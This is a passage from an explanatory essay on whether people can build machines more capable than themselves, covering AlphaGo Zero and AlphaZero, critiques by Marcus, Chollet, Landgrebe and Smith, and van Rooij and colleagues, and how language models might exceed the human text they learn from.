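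The comparison is imperfect. The paper describes the server's games as amateur, so the network trained on them did not learn from the best human play. Self-play could also supply as many games as training required, and it produced 4.9 million in three days.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, which had trained for several months. After 72 hours, it beat that version by 100 games to 0. But AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. When DeepMind trained different designs on the same games, a newer type of network added more than 600 Elo points, and using one network both to choose moves and to predict the winner added about 600 more. A lead of 600 points is enough to win about 97% of games, so much of the 100–0 score reflects better engineering.

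AlphaGo Master is a fairer opponent for AlphaGo Zero because it had the same network design and learning method, though it started from human games and kept some hand-made features. Master had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million games against itself, beat Master by 89 games to 11. The computer scientist Satinder Singh, quoted in Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), said the results suggest that systems based on reinforcement learning can do much better than those that rely on human expertise.

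AlphaGo Zero rediscovered some of what human Go players know, but not always in the order people learn it. After three hours of training it captured stones greedily, like a human beginner, and by 19 hours it had grasped the basics of territory. It found standard corner sequences that professionals use, then came to prefer variations nobody had known. It was late to understand ladders, zigzag chases across the board that are among the first things people learn.

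DeepMind soon extended the method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which captured pieces change sides. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) describe the new version, AlphaZero, in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. They trained a separate network for each game, with nearly identical settings, and tested each network in a 100-game match.

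| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish, a champion chess program | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo, a champion shogi program | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero after three days of training | 60 | – | 40 |

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, during which DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the practice games. One such chip would have needed more than two years to do the same work.

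Stockfish combined fast search with features that experts had refined for years. It examined about 70 million positions a second, while AlphaZero examined about 80,000 and used its network to direct the search to promising moves. Silver and colleagues call this selective search "arguably a more 'human-like' approach". No person could examine anywhere near 80,000 positions a second, so the approach is human-like only in comparison with Stockfish's.

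### The human knowledge that remained

DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero as starting from a blank slate. The psychologist Gary Marcus disputed this in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He argued that a mind's abilities depend on its built-in procedures, its built-in ways of representing the world, its built-in knowledge and its experience. A true blank slate would have minimal built-in procedures and no built-in representations or knowledge, but AlphaGo Zero had plenty of all three.

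AlphaGo Zero's programmers gave it the rules of Go, a convolutional network shaped to fit the board, and a tree search. They also built in the fact that rotating or reflecting a position makes no difference. Most of them knew Go well, and one, Fan Hui, had been European champion.

Marcus compared this with DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games, which received only the pixels, the score and the possible joystick movements. He suspected that the Atari system would have failed at Go, and concluded that AlphaGo Zero's success showed the value of building the right things into a system. He thought AlphaGo Zero had more built in than people do in one respect, since people are not born knowing the size of a Go board. People can also play on a board of another size without relearning the game, which AlphaGo Zero could not do.

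Marcus is right that AlphaGo Zero did not start from a blank slate, and DeepMind's own paper lists most of the built-in knowledge he identifies. Later programs needed less of it, though people still supplied their tree search. AlphaZero did not use the Go board's symmetry under rotation and reflection, and it still beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero. In 2019, DeepMind's MuZero looked ahead using a learned model of what moves lead to instead of the rules. It matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go, and also played Atari games well.

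People gave AlphaGo Zero the rules, the shape of the board and its symmetries, which a beginner can learn in an afternoon and which don't show which moves are good. The search method they supplied was more valuable, but it wasn't enough either, since earlier programs that combined tree search with hand-made Go knowledge had reached only a strong amateur level. DeepMind's researchers knew how to set up a process that would find good moves, and it found moves that none of them could have supplied, not even Fan Hui, who had lost to the first AlphaGo. AlphaGo Zero is therefore a clear counterexample to the strong claim within the game of Go, however much its designers knew about building Go programs.

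The evidence on the weak claim is more mixed. DeepMind did not need to start from human games, and doing so probably made AlphaGo Master weaker. But human games were a quick route to a strong program, and DeepMind published a better method only about a year and a half after the match against Lee Sedol. This was a happier case of Sutton's "bitter lesson", because the same researchers who had used human knowledge later removed it.

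### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

People can design a program that plays a game better than they do, but they cannot then foresee exactly which moves it will make. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* argues that anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move could play chess at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. The programmers could in principle work through the program's calculations with the help of a machine, but they could not predict its moves unaided.

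Yudkowsky calls the resulting state of mind Vingean uncertainty, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Vinge once proposed a story about the first human with amplified intelligence, and his editor replied that nobody could write it. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* argues that we can still know something about a superior mind. As a program gets stronger, we become less sure of its next move but more sure that it will win.

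Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. Suppose you play Deep Blue and, before each of its turns, write down how likely you think each move is. If you have no idea, you might give each of 20 legal moves a probability of 5%. RandomBlue picks its moves at random, using the probabilities you wrote down. Your forecast for the next move is then the same for both opponents, but your forecast for the game is very different. If RandomBlue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably blundered, but if Deep Blue makes the same move, it has probably found something you missed, and you should expect to do worse than before.

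A reader in the online discussion *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence* objected that nobody can predict each toss of a coin, yet about half of many tosses will be heads, and a coin is not intelligent. The forecast for the coin follows from the probabilities of the separate tosses, but your probabilities for Deep Blue's moves are not enough to predict that it will win, since RandomBlue picks moves at random with the same probabilities and loses. To predict the win, you also have to know that Deep Blue selects moves because they lead to one.

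AlphaGo Zero's designers knew its goal because they had set *z* to +1 for a win and trained the network to reach it. They also needed their record of test games to know how well the training had worked. In the second game against Lee Sedol, the earlier program AlphaGo played move 37, which surprised Lee and the commentators and turned out to be exceptionally strong. AlphaGo had calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, a paper on how people learn from programs.

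This uncertainty disappears in games as simple as noughts and crosses, because people already know the best play and a machine cannot improve on it.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

People can understand a move afterwards even if they could not have predicted it. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could detect many human chess concepts in the network's internal activity, although the network had never seen a human game and nobody had rewarded it for playing like a person. Some of what people know about chess evidently comes from the game itself rather than from the human mind. It was harder to find ideas in AlphaZero that people lacked.

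In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract such ideas and teach them to some of the world's best players. When AlphaZero's network processes a position, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to another list of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present in the position.

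To find concepts that nobody had named, the researchers used AlphaZero's search, which selects one line of play in each position and rejects others. They looked for a list of numbers that gave the selected line a score at least as high as the rejected lines at every step, or at least as low if the plan was to prevent something. Among the lists that met this condition, they chose the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. This tends to set most entries to zero, which removes irrelevant information.

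The researchers tested the method on concepts that people had already labelled. On new positions, it distinguished examples of a concept from non-examples 99% of the time when the concept was the presence of particular pieces, and 92% of the time when it was a strategic theme. Amplifying the numbers that represented a theme inside the network also made AlphaZero better at puzzles on that theme, which suggests that the network used the concept when choosing moves.

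The search for new concepts began with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. Most of what it produced was useless for teaching, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters:

- **Teachability.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating the concept, and trained it on some of these positions. A useful concept had to help this student in other positions of the same kind, and help more than training on random positions did. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.
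- **Novelty.** They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games through its network, and the same number from human games. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games varied along 8,269 independent directions and the human games along 7,857. A concept passed if the directions from AlphaZero's games consistently reconstructed it better than those from human games. This removed another 27.1% of what was left.

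An idea that passes the novelty filter fits AlphaZero's games better than it fits human games, but a person may still have thought of it before.

Four grandmasters took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's preferred moves and calculations for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The individual results are anonymous.

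| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, but the percentages are based on few puzzles. They are consistent with 12 puzzles per test for the first three players and 16 for the fourth, who would then have solved only one more puzzle in the final test. On those counts, the players' combined score rose from 13 out of 52 to 24. The final test used different puzzles, which may have been easier, and the study had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. But the scores may understate what the players learned, because they sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

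In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, where a black pawn could chase it away, and then retreated to the grandmaster's square. The detour weakens the shelter around Black's king by drawing the pawn forward, though it seems to waste time. In one line, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight four moves after the detour begins, which works only because the pawn has moved. Provoking a pawn advance is an old idea, but combining it with a slow queen sacrifice was potentially new. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on the concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

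The teaching failed for another concept, which involved taking control of space without hurrying to win back a lost pawn. A grandmaster found the right move in a puzzle before studying the concept but missed the right move in a different puzzle afterwards. Schut and colleagues suspect that human players rely on general principles, such as getting the king to safety early, that AlphaZero never had to adopt. AlphaZero also has no reason to finish a game quickly, while people get tired and often prefer a simpler win.

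The study therefore supports the view that people can partly explain AlphaZero. Its designers understand the whole learning procedure, and experts can learn some of the ideas it produced. But the concepts had no written explanations, so the grandmasters had to work them out from examples. Before that, 97.6% of the candidate concepts had failed a test of whether even another version of AlphaZero could learn them.

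### Human players and the programs' weaknesses

Go professionals have learned from the programs on a much larger scale. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes Ke Jie, then the world's top player, as saying after he lost to AlphaGo Master that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go".

*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim, Griffiths and a colleague, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. The researchers used a superhuman program to estimate how much each move helped or hurt the player's chances of winning. Players began to make significantly better moves after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more new moves, and these became associated with better decisions. Scientific American reported that memorising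 the programs' sequences could not fully explain the improvement.

Other evidence also suggests that the programs caused the change, which timing alone does not prove. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of AI's effect on elite players, describes research in which the quality of Go players' moves stayed fairly stable until a free program became available in early 2017. Move quality then rose by about two percentage points in under two years, and younger players gained most. Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to such a program, did not improve significantly, while their peers outside did. People had learned something useful from the programs that the best players had not found for themselves, although the game is thousands of years old.

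People still cannot match the programs in ordinary play. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* notes that no human has reached an Elo rating above 3,900, compared with AlphaGo Zero's 5,185, and predicts that humans will lose every match. Taken literally, that gap means a human rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600.

That expectation is wrong for some kinds of play. Schut and colleagues mention research from 2022 suggesting that small changes to a position can mislead programs like AlphaZero. Other researchers trained an opponent to find weaknesses in a leading open-source Go program that uses similar methods. This opponent lost to amateurs but beat the superhuman program in most games. Its main strategy was to lead the program into building a large ring of stones, then surround the ring without the program detecting the danger. A strong amateur learned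 the strategy and used it to beat the program repeatedly, without computer help during the games.

Self-play explains how such a gap could remain after millions of practice games. The program learns to beat the opponents that self-play produces, and nothing in training pushed those opponents to play in this strange way. Its Elo rating has the same limitation because it comes from games against opponents that weren't searching for this kind of mistake. The program still beats the best people when they play normal Go, so the weakness doesn't restore the strong claim. But a designer who predicts a win can be wrong, even when the program is superhuman by every ordinary test. Developers have since trained programs against the trick, which helped, but researchers found new versions that still worked.

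## Three arguments that people cannot build a greater intelligence

AlphaGo Zero refutes the strong claim for Go, but Go is one game with fixed rules. Someone can accept that result and still believe that people will never build a machine with greater general intelligence than their own. François Chollet argued for a similar view from the history of human attempts, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith from the limits of mathematics, and Iris van Rooij and her colleagues from a theorem about learning.

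### Billions of brains and no success

Chollet made his argument in a 2017 essay against the intelligence explosion, an idea that the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965. As Salvaggio recounts in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every person at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one.

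The argument about design is separate from the essay's failed appeal to the no-free-lunch theorem, and Mind Matters (2018), a news site about natural and artificial intelligence, quotes it in full. It runs as follows:

1. Billions of people have lived.
2. None of them, working alone, has designed an intelligence greater than their own.
3. If a single human brain could do this, someone would have done it by now.
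4. So a single human brain cannot design an intelligence greater than itself.

The third step is the weak point. *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, an online discussion of the essay, includes the objection that the same reasoning would rule out solving any unsolved problem. By November 1903, billions of people had lived and none had flown a powered aeroplane, but the Wright brothers flew one that December.

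Laplace's rule of succession helps to show the mistake. After *N* failures and no successes, the rule puts the chance of success on the next try at 1/(*N* + 2), assuming that every try has the same chance. If 100 billion lives count as 100 billion tries, the next person has about one chance in 100 billion. But someone born in ancient Egypt had no computer and wasn't trying to build an artificial mind. The relevant attempts began around 1950, and researchers' tools have changed so much since then that even these are hardly repetitions of one experiment.

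Another problem is the word "alone". Probably nobody could design a modern airliner alone from nothing either, but people have built airliners by working together and using earlier work. Chollet accepted that AI would be built this way too, writing that "it is civilization as a whole that will create superhuman AI", with the help of books, computers, mathematics and the work of countless people. If civilisation is the designer, his conclusion about the limit of one brain could be entirely correct and people could still build a superhuman machine, as he expected them to.

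*The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) distinguishes intelligence, which is an individual's cognitive capacity, from techne, a more general ability to solve problems that includes the use of technology. Designing AI takes techne, and a person with a computer and a library has far more of it than someone with much the same brain had in the Stone Age.

To rule out an intelligence explosion, Chollet also had to claim that superhuman AIs, once civilisation has produced them, will be no better than individual humans at developing something greater than themselves. In MIRI's reply to the essay, Yudkowsky argues that this assumes no single agent could get much further on a problem than human civilisation had got with a lot of effort. Deep Blue and AlphaGo Zero are counterexamples, so Chollet would have to explain why designing AI differs from playing chess or Go.

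Yudkowsky also cites a game that Kasparov won against thousands of people, who coordinated their moves in an online forum and were led by four chess masters. One game is weak evidence, and a forum is an awkward way to choose chess moves. Still, the game illustrates fairly well the limit on communication that Griffiths described, which might not apply to the parts of a large machine.

Human failures are poor evidence about other kinds of mind. No chimpanzee has built a rocket, but that doesn't show that people can't. Yudkowsky argues from genetics that people differ only slightly from one another. Suppose a new mental ability required ten genes, each carried by half the population. Only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, too few for natural selection to favour the genes strongly. Almost everyone therefore has the same complicated abilities, and even a genius like the mathematician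 John von Neumann had a brain of roughly the standard human design. Because human brains are so alike, even billions of them are a small sample of the possible designs.

The comparison between a machine and a single person is even weaker because engineers can copy a trained system. If they can run ten thousand copies, the copies can divide up research as a civilisation does. AI systems already do part of this work. Salvaggio reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, estimated with substantial uncertainty that AI assistance explained most of a recent doubling in Anthropic's rate of progress.

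The part of Chollet's case that holds up is about speed. In a podcast interview excerpted in AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*, he accepts that systems can improve themselves, but says that improving one part usually turns another into the bottleneck. If researchers spend 90% of a project thinking and 10% waiting for experiments, thinking a thousand times faster would make the whole project only about ten times faster. Yudkowsky also expects such losses, and guesses that if researchers thought a thousand times faster, progress might speed up only fiftyfold. The two disagree about how tight the bottlenecks are, which affects how quickly machines will improve but doesn't affect whether people can build one that surpasses them.

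Chollet is now trying to build such a system at Ndea, a company he founded with Mike Knoop. In January 2025 he announced that Ndea was working towards "AI capable of true invention, adaptation, and innovation", as The Decoder reported in *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI*. In its profile at the start-up investor Y Combinator, the company lists a team of 15 and promises discoveries "we cannot imagine today".

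Chollet explained his approach in March 2026 in Lightcone's podcast episode *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI*. According to Summify's summary of the interview, *François Chollet*, he wants to replace today's neural networks with a method that searches for the shortest program that explains the data. He gives this roughly a 10–15% chance of working. He also thinks AGI could arrive as early as 2030 and that its core might be fewer than 10,000 lines of code working on a large store of knowledge. In his view, people should not have to take part in each round of improvement.

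None of this strictly contradicts the 2017 essay, because a laboratory full of computers is not a single brain. But one person could read 10,000 lines of code in a few days. If he is right about the size, people have to design only a small part, and the search and the store of knowledge supply the rest. That is close to Ashby's answer to the critics of his chess machine, and it makes the designer's brain capacity matter even less.

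### Minds as systems that mathematics cannot model

Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, make a much stronger claim in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, with a second edition in 2025). They think that AGI is impossible for anyone, however many people work on it. William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the same university, replied to the first edition. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, reconstructs their argument roughly like this:

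1. AI applies mathematics to model the functions of the human brain.
2. The human brain is a complex system.
3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software.
4. Nobody can make a mathematical model that predicts a complex system.
5. So nobody can engineer a machine whose intelligence equals or exceeds a human's.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, and it rules out both human-level and superhuman machines. The second premise depends on Landgrebe and Smith's definition of a complex system, which involves more than having many parts. One feature is that the system's behaviour depends on more than the last step or two. A chess player can choose a good move from the current position, but what a person says next may depend on a remark from ten years ago. Another is that averages lose important information. A thousand throws of one die have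 about the same average as one throw of a thousand dice, but an average over a thousand people is a poor guide to how any one of them will act over a lifetime.

Landgrebe and Smith also reject approximate models, because such models' predictions diverge exponentially from reality. If an error doubles at every step, an error of one part in a million grows as large as the quantity being predicted in about 20 steps, and halving the original error delays this by only one step.

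Rapaport objects that "cannot" in the fourth premise could mean either that nobody currently knows a way to model complex systems or that no such way could exist. Landgrebe and Smith's evidence mostly supports the first claim. They survey existing methods and write, for example, that no one can model the central nervous system with "any existing form of mathematics". Their conclusion requires the second claim, which is far harder to show.

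As an example of a proof that something can never be done, Landgrebe and Smith cite Turing, who showed that a general method for determining which programs will finish would lead to a contradiction. They offer no comparable proof about brains. Instead, they say that the necessary mathematics would have to go further than the invention of calculus, and they cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as authorities who ruled out such mathematics. Rapaport answers that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus either. A textbook on complex systems that Landgrebe and Smith cite also contradicts them, since it describes these systems as algorithmic and rejects the idea that nobody can understand them.

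They also compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine, which would break known laws of physics. But no known law forbids general intelligence, and human brains are physical objects that have it.

Even if they are right about the mathematics, the argument still depends on the third premise, that engineers must emulate the brain. Rapaport distinguishes emulation from simulation. One system simulates another's behaviour if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, by whatever means. It emulates the other if it also goes through the same steps. For example, a child who works out 6 × 7 by adding six sevens and a child who remembers the answer both get 42, so each simulates the other, but neither emulates the other.

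Most AI researchers need only a loose form of simulation. There is no standard human brain to copy, and Rapaport's colleague Stuart Shapiro points out that human-level intelligence is a range. A machine only has to fall somewhere within it. Landgrebe and Smith want a much more detailed model, one that can explain which cells and molecules produce a particular memory in an individual person.

Predicting what one person will do next Tuesday might require that level of detail, but building something that can do what people can do does not. If someone made a perfect copy of a person, tiny differences in what the two saw and heard would soon send their lives in different directions. A forecast of the original's behaviour would be wrong about the copy, even though the copy would be just as intelligent. The exponential growth of errors is therefore a good argument against long-range prediction,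 but it gives little reason to think that people can't build such a system.

People also build many things they can't fully model. Landgrebe and Smith count steam engines and computers among the systems that resist complete mathematical analysis, and engineers make both. Thompson had no equations for the circuit that evolved on his chip, and natural selection produced the human brain without a model. Landgrebe and Smith could fairly reply that Thompson's circuit did one small task and that evolution took hundreds of millions of years. But their premise is that emulation is the *only* way, and evolution is clearly another. Rapaport compares them to someone who argues that nobody can reach the Moon because the only way there is by ladder and no ladder is long enough.

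They reply that inexact predictions are not good enough for a machine that takes over complicated work in the real world, because it has to deal with other complex systems, such as traffic and conversation. They think self-driving cars need the reliability of a mathematical proof. Human drivers have never been that reliable, and Rapaport thinks the sensible test is whether the cars have fewer serious accidents in total, even if some are of a new kind. He also draws on the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, who argued in 1985 that every model has to leave out most of the world, and that anyone who tried to take everything into account would be unable to act. For example, a balloonist is better off working with the temperature and pressure of the air than with the position of every atom.

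Landgrebe and Smith wrote that it was impossible even to begin collecting enough data to train a neural network to respond appropriately in any conversation. By July 2023, Rapaport thought that ChatGPT arguably already responded this well, even though he believed that language models only appeared to understand and reason.

Landgrebe and Smith's argument is stronger if it is about guarantees. Nobody can prove in advance how a system trained on messy data will behave in every situation, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to rely on one. But an unpredictable machine can still be more intelligent than the people who built it.

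### A theorem about learning from human behaviour

Van Rooij, a cognitive scientist, and five colleagues offered a mathematical proof, which Landgrebe and Smith lacked. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), they imagine an engineer called Dr Ingenia, who wants to create human-like AI by training it on examples of human behaviour. They argue that this task is intractable even under idealised conditions.

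A problem is intractable if the time needed to solve it grows so fast with its size that no computer can solve large cases. For a problem of size 100, a method that takes *n*³ steps on a problem of size *n* needs a million steps, while one that takes 2^*n* steps needs about 10^30.

Michael Guerzhoy, of the University of Toronto, restates the formal problem in his rebuttal, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024). Ingenia can draw as many examples as she likes from a source D. Each example pairs a situation with what a person did in it. She has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, such that

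Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The symbols mean the following:

- s is a new situation from the same source, and n is the size of its description.
- A(s) is what the program does in that situation.
- B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that would be suitably human-like in situation s.
- |B_s|/|B| is therefore the chance of behaving suitably by picking at random.
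- ε(n) is the margin by which the program has to beat chance. It may shrink as situations get bigger, but no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed number d.

The requirement is very lenient. Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours and ten of them are suitable, so that random choice succeeds 1% of the time. If n is 100 and the margin is 1/n², the program only has to succeed 1.01% of the time. Ingenia's method doesn't have to find such a program on every attempt, as long as its success rate does not shrink too quickly. If she can't meet this requirement, building anything that deserves to be called human-like AI would seem hopeless.

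Van Rooij and colleagues prove the result by reduction, which means showing that a fast solution to one problem would give a fast solution to another that is known to be hard. In the hard problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance, a source produces strings of 0s and 1s, each with a one-bit answer attached. Either some short, efficient program always gets the answer right, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and the task is to tell which is true. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara published a proof that learning problems of this kind are NP-hard, a class of problems that most computer scientists believe have no fast solution.

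The reduction goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose Ingenia has a fast method that learns to behave like a person.
2. Feed it examples from Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat each string as a situation and its one-bit answer as the behaviour. There are two possible behaviours and one is right, so chance is 50%.
3. Test the resulting program on fresh examples. If a perfect short program exists, Ingenia's method should sometimes return one that clearly beats 50%. If no short program can beat chance, it never will.
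4. A few repetitions therefore reveal which case holds. That would be a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance, so Ingenia's method cannot exist.

Guerzhoy finds the mistake in the second step. Ingenia's method only had to learn from human behaviour, but the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance aren't human behaviour and can come from any source that a computer can sample quickly. The first step doesn't imply that the method would work on them. A proof that no method works for every such source would not show that no method can learn from human behaviour.

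Van Rooij and colleagues use the letter D for both human behaviour and any source of examples, which makes the switch between them easy to miss. If D means human behaviour, they have not shown that Perfect-vs-Chance reduces to Ingenia's problem. If D means any source, the proof can work, but the theorem is then about learning arbitrary patterns from examples. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some patterns are easy to compute but practically impossible to learn this way.

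To show that the argument must be wrong, Guerzhoy replaces "AGI" in it with "recognising the images in ImageNet". The mathematics stays the same, because the proof uses no facts about people. It would follow that no one can train a network to classify those photographs, but researchers did so in 2012. The argument would also rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones, which is a trivial task.

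Worst-case results often mislead in this way, because a problem that is hard in general may not be hard in a particular case. The SAT problem, for example, is to decide whether some choice of "true" and "false" for a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions. No one knows a method that is fast for every list. But if each condition involves only two variables, an ordinary computer can solve even very long lists quickly.

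Van Rooij and colleagues appear to think it matters that D is not completely arbitrary, since a computer has to be able to sample from it quickly. Guerzhoy finds this restriction far too weak. It still allows sources that produce strings of symbols no person would ever write, and sources whose answers come from cryptographic functions, which engineers design to be impossible to reverse. Human behaviour has much more structure. For example, chess players' moves must follow the rules of chess.

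Someone might try to repair the proof by finding a part of human behaviour that really is unlearnable, such as carrying out a cryptographic algorithm. Because people can hold so little in working memory, they would usually do a long calculation like this on paper. If the training data include the paper, the learner sees every intermediate step, which makes its job much easier. Leaving the paper out makes the problem artificial, because a learner can't be expected to predict messages encrypted with a secret key it has never seen, and this has little to do with human intelligence. Most algorithms complex enough to be hard to learn from behaviour probably also exist as published computer code, which the learner could read.

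Any repair to the proof would also need a mathematical definition of "human-like", which nobody has yet, and would have to account for inductive biases, the assumptions built into a learner. An unbiased search through all possible programs may be hopeless even when a learner whose assumptions suit the data succeeds, as convolutional networks did with photographs. Guerzhoy argues that a corrected proof would have to show that no learner has suitable biases, though he does not count their neglect as an error in the existing proof.

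The theorem sets no minimum difficulty for the task real engineers face. Van Rooij and colleagues gave Ingenia idealised conditions so that, if the task was intractable for her, it would be even harder for real engineers. But they also made her task harder in one way, by requiring a method that works on any source. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that no proof shows that AGI is inevitable.

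### What the arguments would prove if they were sound

Yudkowsky mentions a standard question for anyone who claims to have proved AGI impossible: why doesn't the argument rule out humans? Chollet's reasoning about brains, applied to apes a few million years ago, would have suggested that nothing could be much cleverer than an ape. Landgrebe and Smith say that language is too complex for any adequate mathematical model, but children learn to speak without one. Children also learn human-like behaviour largely from examples. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that evolution has prepared children's brains for the task. That is reasonable, but it implies that the right built-in biases can make the task manageable. The question is then whether engineers can find biases that work for a machine.

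The arguments also differ in what they would prove. If Chollet's argument were sound, a person working alone could not design a greater intelligence, but a research field still might. Without the premise that emulation is the only way, Landgrebe and Smith's argument would rule out only perfect software copies of brains. The Ingenia theorem would rule out learning to behave like a person from examples of people's behaviour.

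Only Chollet's argument concerns the limits of a human designer. Landgrebe and Smith argue that mathematics cannot model a brain, and van Rooij and colleagues argue that no fast method can learn from human behaviour. Either claim, if true, would apply equally to a designer who could hold four thousand things in mind and one who can hold four. Neither argument therefore supports the idea that people's small working memories limit what they can build.

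Their arguments also concern machines that resemble people. A company that wants a program to discover drugs or prove theorems may not care whether it behaves like a person, and making a program more humanlike can conflict with making it better at its task. DeepMind's self-taught Go network beat the one trained on human games, even though it was worse at predicting professionals' moves.

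## Language models, trained on human writing

AlphaZero could learn chess without human games because a short list of rules determines who has won. Nobody has such a list for medicine, law or conversation. Developers of language models therefore start from human writing, training a neural network on an enormous amount of text to predict each word from the words before it. A network that learns from people might never become better than they are, and it might also end up thinking as they do. These possibilities are separate, because a machine could surpass people by thinking in the same way but faster, or fall short of them while thinking quite differently.

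### The case for a ceiling

In this kind of training, a network scores best when its probabilities match how often people continue a text in each way. If 30% of writers get a fact wrong, a perfect imitator will get it wrong 30% of the time. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove that under simple assumptions such an imitator cannot outscore the best of the experts it learned from. Suppose three experts score 60, 70 and 80 on a test, and each is equally likely to have written any answer in the training data. A perfect imitator in effect picks one of them at random for each question, so it scores 70 on average.

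Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, accept that human text has given language models a wide range of skills. But they expect the best of this text to run out soon, and it cannot contain a theorem or a technology that nobody has thought of yet. A model also learns the errors in its training text. One trained on the reasoning of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by appealing to spirits. People gave up that way of thinking because they tested ideas against the world, which a model that only imitates people never does.

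Silver and Sutton see the same weakness in human feedback. Once a model can predict text, developers usually ask people to rate its answers and then train it to earn better ratings. The raters judge an answer before anyone has acted on it, so the model cannot discover a strategy that the raters don't appreciate. Silver and Sutton prefer "grounded" rewards, which depend on consequences. For a cake recipe, a grounded reward could come from people who ate the cake and said whether they liked it, rather than from an expert who read the recipe and guessed how good it was.

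Sutton went further that September in *Richard Sutton* (2025), an interview by Dwarkesh Patel. He said that language models predict what a person would say, not what will happen. He argued that because they have no goal, there is no right thing for them to say. When Patel suggested that predicting the next word is a goal, Sutton answered that it can't be a real one, because it doesn't change anything in the world.

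In a later podcast, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton took a more mixed view, calling language models both a positive and a negative example of his "bitter lesson". They let researchers use huge amounts of computation, but they depend on the internet, which is finite, and he expects that dependence to hold them back eventually.

These arguments are strong against a system that only imitates, but developers have at least three ways to get more than imitation from human text.

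### Pooling many fallible teachers

Suppose three experts answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right 70% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.7³, or 34.3%. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 44.1%. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time, more often than any one expert. With eleven such experts, the majority is right about 92% of the time.

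Lowering a language model's "temperature", a setting that controls how strongly it favours its most likely options, can have the same effect as a vote like this without anyone counting votes. In a chess position where 40% of weak players find the best move and 10% choose each of six different blunders, a model that imitates them perfectly plays the best move 40% of the time. At a temperature close to zero, the same model plays the best move every time because it is the most likely one.

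Zhang and colleagues tested this under controlled conditions by training networks to predict moves in chess games from Lichess, without giving them the rules. One network was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. At a temperature close to zero, the first two played at a level of around 1500, well above any player in their training data. Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions, presumably those where a weak player is likely to make a mistake that loses the game.

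The third network did not surpass its teachers. Zhang and colleagues think this is because its training games were less varied. A vote removes random mistakes, which may be most of what separates a player rated 1000 from one rated 1500. Random mistakes don't explain the gap between 1500 and 2000. Stronger players seem to go wrong in similar ways, and a vote can't correct an error that most of the voters share. If each of the three experts were right only 30% of the time, their majority would be right 21.6% of the time.

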